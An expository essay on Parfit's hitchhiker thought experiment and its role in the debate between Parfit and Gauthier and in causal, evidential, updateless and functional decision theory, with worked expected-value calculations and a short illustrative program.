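# Parfit's hitchhiker and its use in updateless and functional decision theory

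## The stranded driver in Reasons and Persons, and why Parfit thought paying irrational

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about promises and rational choice. A traveller stuck in a desert needs a lift, and a passing stranger will give it only in return for money that the traveller cannot hand over until the journey ends. By then the traveller has had the lift and gains nothing by paying. But if the stranger can tell beforehand that the traveller won't pay, the stranger will refuse the lift. Philosophers and decision theorists use the case to ask whether it can be rational to keep a costly promise when breaking it carries no penalty. The case also raises the more general question of whether to judge an act by its own results or by the results of being the kind of person who does it.

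The case takes up one paragraph on page 7 of a book by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit held that a purely self-interested man would come off badly in the desert, and that this does nothing to make paying rational. Many later writers have kept his case and drawn the opposite conclusion. (The name "hitchhiker" is also later. Parfit's man has a car, and it has broken down.)

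### The Self-interest Theory

The paragraph is part of Parfit's argument about a theory of rationality he calls the Self-interest Theory, or S. The central claim of S is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that his own life go as well as possible for him. S also claims that a person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for himself. When he is unsure of the results, S tells him to choose the act with the greatest expected benefit, calculated by multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability and adding the results. S leaves open whether a life goes well because of happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or certain goods such as knowledge and liberty.

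Someone who lives by S may love his family and take much of his happiness from theirs, so he need not be selfish in the ordinary sense. Nor need he spend his days calculating. Parfit therefore drops the word "self-interested" and describes such a person as never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Being like this is often not good for the person. Parfit calls S "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aim S gives him achieves it less well overall because he tries. He sets aside people who fail through bad judgment, such as a thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and keeps misjudging. He is interested in people who never choose the worse act but still do worse because of their dispositions.

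Parfit's opening example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would avoid the collapses, but the work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. The example works only if a good life is a happy one. If a good life consists in getting what one most wants, Kate may be doing what is best for her, because she most wants her books to be good. Parfit adds the desert case to avoid relying on the assumption that a good life is a happy one.

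### The night in the desert

A man is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. He cannot pay now, so he promises to pay when they arrive. Parfit adds that the man is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The man also knows that he is never self-denying, so he never does what he knows will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. Since he cannot hide this, the stranger knows it too, and the man spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep his word even when doing so would be worse for him, the stranger would have driven him home.

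Parfit answers the objection that a self-interested man ought to decide to pay, since the decision would be good for him and the stranger would then believe him. Nobody, Parfit says, can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does such things. To decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying, and Parfit stipulates that he would believe this only if it were true. The man in the example would then have become a trustworthy man, who gets the ride. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the same difficulty. A billionaire offers a million dollars for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not one then drinks it, but someone who foresees having no reason to drink it seems unable to form the intention.

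The reply works as long as the man's disposition is a settled fact about him, like his blushing. The philosopher Parfit was answering would not accept that assumption.

### Why the payment stays irrational

Parfit denies that the night in the desert refutes S, or even counts against it. According to S, being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition, but a person should aim to be rational only so far as this makes his life go better. Being never self-denying makes the stranded man's life go worse. So, according to S, he has most reason to make himself trustworthy, if he can, and would be irrational not to. His bad night results from a disposition that he had reason, according to S, to lose. Parfit compares him to a patient whose doctor tells him to move to a healthier climate, and who refuses and dies through no fault of the doctor's.

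Suppose the man does make himself trustworthy, gets home and pays. Parfit calls the payment irrational, even though the man gains a lot by being someone who makes it. The man still believes that paying is worse for him, and by S that is enough to make the act irrational, although it was rational to acquire the disposition. Parfit calls this combination rational irrationality, in which someone acts irrationally from a motive or belief that it was rational to acquire or keep. Kate can defend herself by saying that her bouts of overwork result from a motive that does her more good than harm, and that she could avoid them only by losing the motive. Parfit writes that she may regard the irrationality of her acts "with complacency". The trustworthy man can defend his payment in the same way.

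This is a verdict by the standard of S, which Parfit rejects later in the book for other reasons. He also allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a promise at one's own expense. He claims only that the benefits of being trustworthy are not such a ground.

### Two bridges from disposition to act

Even if it was rational to become trustworthy, concluding that it is rational to pay requires a further principle. Parfit considers two. According to G1, if it would be rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational to cause himself to lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. Under G2, if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational for him, then the act is rational for him. G2 matters because a man may be unable to become trustworthy without first believing that it is rational to keep promises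 even when doing so is worse for him.

Parfit argues against G1 with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* inspired it. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner telephone the police, who are fifteen minutes away. He demands that the owner open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, since the robber may kill the whole family to silence witnesses. The owner has a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short while, and he drinks it. Soon he is reeling about the room, saying that he loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. Threats and torture are now useless, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber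 is in the house. Yet what the owner does under the drug is plainly crazy, and if that is right, G1 is false.

Parfit argues against G2 with a story set on a desert island. In My Slavery, two people live there, both transparent and never self-denying, until one of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when that is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by threatening to set it off he makes the other man work for him. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave can escape by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, which involves making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. According to S, this is worth the risk, because no sensible master would threaten a man who is sure to ignore him. In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, the master has a lapse of memory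 and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the other has just picked. The former slave acts on his new belief and refuses, and they both die. Parfit concludes that acquiring the belief was rational but refusing to hand over the coconut was not.

Parfit also has an objection that does not rely on the bomb example or target G2. He objects to the inference that keeping costly promises must be rational because S implies that people should believe it is. If S is true, that belief is false, because it contradicts S. If S is false, its implication that people should hold the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

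### Gauthier's side of it

Parfit's target was David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who tried to derive morality from self-interest. The notes to *Reasons and Persons* cite Gauthier's 1975 article "Reason and Maximization" for the claim that a transparent person does better to become trustworthy, and Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says that the earlier argument was an attempt to refute Gauthier. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, contrasted a "straightforward maximizer", who always seeks his own greatest utility, with a "constrained maximizer", who refrains from this for the sake of fair cooperation. The constrained maximizer can expect to do better, since others will cooperate with him. Gauthier concluded that acting from this disposition is rational even when the act itself leaves him worse off.

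He put the view most carefully in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which adapts the desert case to two neighbouring farmers. Their crops ripen a week apart, and each would do better with the other's help. The farmer whose crops ripen first will retire to Florida straight after the harvest, so he would gain nothing by returning the favour. He is also a poor deceiver, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he chooses each act only by its consequences at the time, he cannot sincerely promise to help, so he harvests alone.

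One could reply that this is the best a rational man in his position can do. Gauthier rejects that reply and disagrees with Parfit about the man who "cannot" decide to pay. He argues that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that being a bad liar does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to him on the basis of his reasons, and the man is able to return the help but lacks a reason to. If the usual account of his reasons leaves him worse off by his own measure, Gauthier would sooner change the account than advise him to become irrational.

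Gauthier thinks his opponents draw a false parallel between acts and beliefs. A belief can be useful and still false, because truth is a standard that does not depend on how anyone reasons. The parallel requires a similar standard for acts, namely whether an act makes one's life go best from that moment on, so that a useful disposition might produce acts that fall short of it. Gauthier sees no reason to posit such a standard. He proposes to assess a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. A person can choose to promise sincerely and perform, or to do without the promise, but not to promise sincerely and then cheat, because promising sincerely means intending to perform.

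There is a limit. Keeping one's word is rational only if it leaves one better off than if one had never given it. The stranded man passes, since he would rather be at home without the reward money than in the desert with it. Someone whose threat has failed normally does not pass. He is already worse off than if he had kept quiet, and carrying out the threat would add to the loss. (Gauthier later in the article makes room for a general policy of threatening that pays off overall.)

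### How far the counterexamples reach

According to Parfit, Gauthier first accepted that refusing the coconut would be rational, and only later added this limit, which requires that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The revised view no longer implies that refusing is rational in the original case, because the disposition has just proved disastrous. Parfit then changed the case so that becoming a threat-ignorer had once saved the man's life, leaving him better off overall even with the explosion. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse and die. The 1994 test appears to have the same result, because the man did better with the disposition than he would have without it.

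Parfit also revised the robbery case to answer Gauthier's objection that the owner's crazy behaviour is rational on anyone's view, because it is useful in convincing the robber. In the new version the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy behaviour serves no purpose. The owner beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

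Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interest. The man on the island would then give up the coconut. But the stranded man would also keep his money, breaking the promise that Gauthier's principle was supposed to defend. His trustworthiness helped him in the desert, but once home he would do better without it for just long enough to break the promise.

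Against G1 and G2 the counterexamples succeed. Both are universal claims, one clear exception is enough to sink each, and the repaired robbery in particular is hard to resist. Whether they also show that *paying* is irrational is much less clear. The owner's violence does nobody any good. The payment is half of an exchange whose price the man knew in advance and which he still prefers to no exchange at all. One can give up G1 and G2 and hold on to something narrower, that a commitment is worth honouring when the whole arrangement, costs included, beats never having made it. Of Parfit's cases only the repaired coconut touches that principle, and it needs a disposition so blunt that it makes no exception even for certain death. (Parfit stipulates that a more flexible one would not have been as good for the man. Gauthier had made a similar point himself.)

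Parfit's weightier objection is that a useful policy requires the intention or disposition, while the costly acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". On this view, the man in the desert got his ride by being trustworthy at midnight, and handing over the money at home does nothing to secure it. Anyone who thinks he should pay has to explain what is wrong with this argument.

### The version now in use

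The case has since moved from moral philosophy into decision theory, where people now discuss a version with numbers. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent who is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000, where dollars stand for utility, or how much she values an outcome. The question is whether she should pay once she has reached the city.

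In the newer version, the agent stands to lose her life, which she values at a thousand times the fare, rather than just a night. Parfit's man gives himself away by blushing, so his trouble can be attributed to a quirk of his own. In the newer version, the driver reads the agent and is occasionally wrong, which makes the driver a fallible predictor of what the agent will do. The largest change is that Yudkowsky and Soares ask which act is rational once the agent is in the city, and judge a theory by its answer. Parfit took it as settled that paying is irrational by S, and asked whether that was an objection to S.

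The predictor links the case to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. She leaves before the agent chooses.

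The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about what to do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected value conditional on learning that one has done them. Taking one box is good evidence that the box is full, so taking one is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they cause. The act cannot change what is already in the box, so if *p* is the chance that it is full, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both, and she usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor foresaw her choice.

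In symbols, with *V* for the value of the outcome, *x* for what the agent has observed and *a* for an act, each theory selects the act that maximises one of these quantities:

$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}(V \mid x, a) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}(V \mid x, do(a))$$

The *do* marks an intervention. The agent supposes that she performs the act, works out its effects, and holds everything else fixed.

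CDT and EDT no longer disagree once the agent is in the city, because the observation *x* now includes the fact that she is alive and out of the desert. For the CDT agent, paying causes a loss of $1,000 and gains her nothing. The EDT agent reaches the same answer. In Newcomb's problem she had not seen inside the box, so her choice was evidence about whether it held a million dollars. Here she already knows that the driver picked her up, so paying is evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. One can therefore use either theory to work out the expected benefit in Parfit's S, since on both of them keeping the promise at the cash machine costs $1,000 and breaking it costs nothing.

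In the desert, an agent of either kind who foresees this cannot honestly say that she will pay. She would commit herself to paying if she could, much as Parfit's man had reason to make himself trustworthy. If she can't, she has to lie, and 99 times in 100 the driver detects the lie and leaves her there.

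## Choosing a policy instead of an act: Drescher, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai

Parfit called the payment an unwelcome side-effect because it does nothing to bring about the ride. He assumed that an act can serve an end only by helping to cause it. The computer scientist Gary Drescher rejected that assumption in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He argued that it can be rational to act for the sake of something the act doesn't cause, and even for the sake of something the agent already has. In 2009, on the discussion forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer engineer Wei Dai looked for a general decision procedure that would select such acts.

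### Drescher on acts that do not cause their ends

Drescher came to the problem through determinism. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he describes choice as a kind of computation. An agent works out what would be the case if it took each available action, then takes the action whose outcome it prefers. The agent still carries out this computation if the laws of physics already settle the result, just as someone adding two numbers still adds them even though the sum is inevitable. Drescher therefore rejects the idea that determinism makes choosing pointless.

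Drescher then asks what an agent may count as something that "would be the case" if it acted a certain way. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and call a past state of the universe a P-state if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is up a billion years later. If he wants the state a billion years ago to have been a P-state, he only has to raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but the past state would be a P-state if he raised his hand and would not be one if he didn't. Drescher argues that keeping his hand down because the past is fixed would be fatalism, since in a deterministic world the position of his hand is fixed too.

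Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the agent takes only the large box, then the earlier state of the universe was one that leads to her doing so, and a predictor who examined that state would have filled the large box. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she can see into both boxes. The predictor has simulated what she would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and has put the money there only if the simulated agent took that box alone. Drescher claims that if she sees the million, she should still leave the $1,000 behind. If she took both boxes, the large one would have been empty, even though she can see that it is full and nothing she does will empty it. He concedes that this is very hard to believe, but points out that people who reject it never get to see the million.

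Drescher does not mention the hitchhiker in the talk, but the reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, on the site GreaterWrong, treats the two problems as structurally similar if the traveller values her life at $1,000,000. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and the fare corresponds to the $1,000 left behind. By Drescher's reasoning she should pay, because if she were to refuse, the driver would have left her in the desert. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, describes a harsher version from Drescher's book. The predictor errs 1% of the time and fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone whether it looked full or empty. If the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, an agent with this policy has to take the empty box and leave the $1,000. The hitchhiker faces no such demand, because she has no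 fare to pay if the driver leaves her in the desert.

Drescher applies the argument to ethics as well as to puzzles. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a dollar more whatever the other player does. But if both players can find the correct answer and know this about each other, each can reason that the other will reach the same conclusion she does. She can then cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation, even though she does not cause it. Drescher extends this reasoning to people who help one person and receive help from another, even when they have already received it, and arrives at something like the golden rule.

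Paying the driver would be an act of this kind, though the traveller is connected to the driver much more strongly than two strangers are to each other. The driver looks at her and acts on what he sees, while the strangers are connected only by the similarity of their reasoning. Drescher concedes that he knows of no satisfactory treatment of players who are less than perfectly rational.

Sympathetic readers had trouble with the non-causal relation that Drescher calls "subjunctive". Tom Clark, in his review *Good and Real* (2006), admits that it was not intuitive to him after a first reading. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor, in *Good and Real* (2009), agrees that one should take one box. But the reviewer thinks that if the relation is more than a correlation, it is causation, and we should say that the choice causes the money to be in the box.

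Correlation alone is not enough, since EDT already takes it into account and a traveller who follows EDT still keeps her money. Drescher needs a relation that still holds after the agent has seen the outcome, but he acknowledges that he does not define one. In the talk, he sets out the answers he thinks a good theory would have to give and leaves the theory to others.

### Yudkowsky's hitchhiker

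In Yudkowsky's retelling, the traveller is dying of thirst, and she and the driver are both perfectly selfish agents of the kind game theorists study. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading brief facial expressions. He will take her to town only if he expects to gain from it, so he asks whether she will give him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. She says yes, but he sees that she is lying and drives off without her.

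Parfit did not think it an objection to S that a traveller would do well to become someone who pays. Yudkowsky counted this as a failure in a decision theory because he was asking how an AI that can rewrite its own code should make decisions. A machine that starts with CDT and expects to meet drivers like Parfit's will replace CDT with something else. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that is "reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent who uses it would not choose to replace it. He also wanted the theory to recommend paying directly, without treating precommitment as a separate step. These are requirements for designing an agent. Parfit could accept them, and agree that a trustworthy man is well designed for the desert, without accepting that the payment is rational.

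Yudkowsky reported that he had such a theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), and that it handled the hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) builds it from the networks that causal theorists use to trace the effects of an act. Yudkowsky adds the agent's own computation and its correlations with other computations to the network, and treats the agent as that computation. An agent following TDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. TDT gives the same answer as CDT in Solomon's Problem, where an act is a sign of a bad outcome but does not contribute to it.

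TDT works when the other party's behaviour depends in a simple way on the agent's choice, as the driver's does. It fails on counterfactual mugging, a case devised by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, provided that Omega predicted she would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks her for the $1,000.

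An agent who expected many such offers would turn herself into someone who pays. Yet by the time Omega asks, she knows that the coin landed heads and that she won't get the million. The traveller in the city at least still has her life, which she gained by being someone who pays. This agent would have gained only if the coin had landed tails, and she knows it didn't. Yudkowsky wrote that he seemed to want to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and that he had no good formal way to do it.

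### Dai's theory, step by step

In August 2009, Dai proposed the theory later named updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y. It chooses Y by considering what would follow if S, given X, returned one string rather than another.

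The most direct consequence of choosing Y is that any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y, which may alter its later steps. The choice also has logical consequences. If another program contains a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as S, choosing Y settles what that subroutine returns too, though neither one acts on the other. Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, with S running inside it. An agent who doesn't know which program describes her universe considers a list of candidates, and her preferences concern how all of them run.

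Let *E* stand for one complete way in which the programs on the list might run, and *U(E)* for how much the agent values it. Let *P*<sub>Y</sub>*(E)* be the probability she gives to *E* on the supposition that S returns Y when given X. She then chooses

$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

The formulas for EDT and CDT condition on the observation *x*, so the agent discards every possibility that *x* rules out. Dai's agent instead keeps the probabilities she had before seeing X, and uses X to identify which calls to S will return her output. She may ignore a program only when it never runs S on X and nothing else in it depends logically on her output.

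Dai illustrates this with a short program for counterfactual mugging, using smaller sums. The AI, S, starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program predicts what S would return on "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, an AI that gives has nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses has $100 either way. When the AI receives the input "heads", the tails branch still has half the weight, because what happens there depends on the output the AI is about to return. Even a poor predictor is enough, because giving is better whenever it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

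An agent who never updates can still learn from evidence, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw an AI must state the probability that the next ball is red, for a score that rewards accuracy. Its input is the record of earlier draws. The best output for any record is the proportion of red balls among those left, so the AI should say 4/9 after one red ball, as an ordinary Bayesian would. The two approaches give different answers only when an agent's output on seeing X also matters in worlds where she does not see X.

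### The hitchhiker as a program

Dai's post has no program for the hitchhiker, but the following illustration puts the case in his form, with the modern version's stakes.

```python
def P():
    value = 0
    if driver_predict(S, "in the city") == "pay":
        if S("in the city") == "pay":
            value -= 1000        # rescued, then pays
    else:
        value -= 1000000         # left in the desert
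    return value
```

The traveller's output matters in two places. It determines whether she hands over the money in the city, and it also affects what the driver predicts in the desert. If the driver is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike, the two policies are worth

$$\text{pay: } 0.99(-1{,}000) + 0.01(-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.99(-1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01(0) = -990{,}000$$

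Once in the city, CDT and EDT travellers refuse to pay because they no longer count the possibility that the driver leaves them behind. The updateless traveller pays because they still include that possibility when calculating expected utility.

The driver need not be anything like a perfect lie detector. If he is right with probability *p* about both kinds of traveller, paying is better when

$$-1{,}000p - 1{,}000{,}000(1-p) > -1{,}000{,}000p$$

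which holds when *p* is above about 50.03%. Almost any skill beyond guessing is enough, because the fare is so small beside the life. At a fare of $500,000 the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

The driver does have to treat payers and refusers differently, though. If he gives everyone a lift, or believes everyone who promises to pay, both get the same ride and the best policy is to refuse to pay. Dai's theory therefore supports keeping promises only to people whose help depends on whether one would keep them, which is much less than ordinary morality requires.

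Parfit could accept all of this arithmetic. But Dai also claims that the traveller should still choose by the same calculation when she is standing at the cash machine, and the arithmetic cannot establish that.

### The 2010 correction

Dai's first version chose an output for the input the agent had actually received. In 2010 he found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

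Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2's. Suppose that choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry the same goes for B, so both copies get nothing whichever they choose. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. Then A and B look equally good to copy 1, and it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so again neither gets anything.

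The corrected theory, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies, each of which assigns an output to every possible input. Here there are four. Two of them give both copies the same letter and earn nothing. The other two give them different letters and earn $10 each. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, and each looks up the letter for its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For each policy *f*, let *M(f,E)* be the probability that the programs run as *E* if the agent adopts *f*. The agent finds

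$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and on receiving X returns *f\**(X). She need not calculate again as long as she remembers *f\**.

The correction makes no difference to the hitchhiker program, which runs S on only one input. It does make plain what kind of theory this is. The traveller at the cash machine looks up what her best policy prescribes there, and she worked that policy out without using the fact that she had arrived. (In Dai's *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, he sketches another version that seems to solve the copying problem without a built-in rule to ignore the input until the end.)

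The repair works for agents who share both code and preferences. Dai suspected that no similar repair would work in general for agents who differ in these respects.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai pointed out gaps in his 2009 proposal. An agent with limited computing power cannot be certain what follows from its output, so he gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities, but left open how the subroutine would work. He also did not know how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. By 2023 he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and he thought this line of work had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised.

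One of Dai's worries is that people may not have the kind of preferences UDT requires, which stay the same whatever the agent observes. People seem to have what he calls indexical values, which depend on who and where they are. The traveller cares about dying in the desert while she is there, but once in the city she may care only about the life she now has, and not about a loss in a world she knows to be unreal. The −$1,000,000 in the sum would then give her no reason to pay. Dai does not think that this vindicates CDT, because someone with indexical values who could modify herself would have reason to get rid of them. He regards the matter as open.

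Another problem concerns Yudkowsky's argument that agents would abandon CDT if they could. Suppose a large population is mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify, and its members are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do, and the CDT agents defect. With Drescher's payoffs and 1% of the population using CDT, a UDT agent can expect about $98 and a CDT agent about $99, so a CDT agent has no reason to convert. This undermines the broader claim that a self-modifying agent would always move away from CDT. It doesn't affect the calculation in Parfit's hitchhiker, because there the driver can read the traveller.

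The usual story fixes the fare at $100 and so leaves out bargaining. With a driver who is 99% accurate, the policy of paying beats the policy of refusing at any fare below about $989,900, so a perfectly selfish driver has reason to ask for far more than $100. The traveller would like to have a policy of refusing exorbitant fares, provided that the driver sees this in time and lowers his price, but the driver would like to have a policy of never lowering it. Each gains by committing to a hard line before working out what the other will do. Decision theorists call this a commitment race, and Dai lists it among the problems that UDT has not solved.

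UDT also assumes that an agent can inspect her own source code, which people can't do. A human traveller has to guess how closely the driver's judgement follows what she will do. Because the break-even point is low, a rough guess that he is better than chance is enough. A more basic problem affects both humans and machines. To find the value of refusing, the agent supposes that S returns "refuse" on the input "in the city". If S in fact returns "pay", this supposition is mathematically impossible, and it isn't clear what else she should assume with it, including what the driver predicts. Dai's original theory left this to the mathematical intuition subroutine, and in 2023 he still considered it unsolved.

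## How functional decision theory justifies paying

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), which offers a more definite way to take the step that Dai had left open. FDT treats an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. To weigh an act, the agent asks what would happen if the function had that output wherever anything computes or predicts it. So when the traveller at the cash machine considers refusing to pay, she imagines that the driver predicted her refusal and left her in the desert.

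### Calculators, scribes and drivers

The theory needs an account of what depends on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and their circuits may be different. But anyone who sees one of them display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the behaviour of both machines depends on the same function. A faulty circuit would weaken the dependence without removing it.

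Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something different if the calculator had displayed something different. Correlation alone is not enough. If the Paris calculator is pink and a calculator in Tokyo happens to be pink too, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Two systems can also be subjunctively dependent without a shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately, their calculators would still agree.

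*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes twins, who run similar decision functions, from predictors, who take another agent's decision function as an input to their own. It classes the hitchhiker's driver as a predictor rather than a twin of the traveller. The driver gets this input from the traveller's face. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that what her algorithm will output in the city determines both whether she pays and what she knows in the desert about whether she will pay. She can't keep that knowledge from showing in her expression. The driver's prediction therefore depends on her own foresight, and the driver could learn much less from the face of a traveller who had no idea what she would do in the city.

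For FDT to justify paying, the driver's forecast must be reliable and must also depend on the hitchhiker's decision. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because her eyes would be the same colour whatever she decided. By the same reasoning, she would not pay a driver who picked up everyone with an honest-looking face, if looking honest did not depend on whether she would pay.

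This gives FDT an answer to Parfit's side-effect objection. On FDT, the traveller chooses what her decision function returns for "I am in the city", and both the payment and the driver's judgement depend on that output. To imagine getting the ride without paying, she would have to imagine the function returning one answer for her and a different one for the driver who read her correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

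### What changes in the formula

FDT uses the same kind of formula as CDT. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities and *G* a graph whose arrows record what depends on what. The two theories select the act *a* that maximises

$$\text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big)$$

$$\text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

The CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, such as keeping her hand in her pocket at the cash machine, and holds everything earlier fixed. The FDT agent instead intervenes on the output of her decision function. In her model, that output affects both her hand and the driver's judgement in the desert, so both change.

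The CDT agent conditions on the observation *x*, whereas the FDT agent, like Dai's, uses it only to identify which output she is choosing. Her function's outputs for "in the city" and "still in the desert" are separate variables. If she sets the first to "refuse", the driver probably foresees this and she never reaches the city. The expected values are the same as under Dai's method, so she pays.

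(Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as Dai's corrected theory does. They use the simpler formula because the two come apart only in some problems with several agents.)

### Why the hitchhiker matters to the case for FDT

EDT already recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a theory that also recommends this adds little. The usual objection to EDT comes from the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives nearly everyone who has it a fatal cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. EDT recommends that she refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT recommends that she smoke, because abstaining can't remove a lesion.

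FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and with CDT about the smoking lesion problem. It treats them differently because the predictor acts on a model of the agent's decision, and a lesion contains no such model. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a test that shows the difference. The test offers a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take one box, before the predictor has made a prediction, and one not to smoke, before any cancer spreads. The agent will accept the first and reject the second, since only the first causes the agent to do better.

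| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | takes one box | refrains | refuses to pay |
| CDT | takes both boxes | smokes | refuses to pay |
| FDT | takes one box | smokes | pays |

Someone could match FDT on the first two problems by following EDT in one and CDT in the other. Switching between them would not help the hitchhiker in the city, because both theories recommend refusing to pay. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares think the hitchhiker problem shows more clearly what is new in their theory.

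The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. The agent must also be unsure of her own desires, because otherwise she could already infer from her desire to smoke that she probably has the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and suggest that philosophers drop it.

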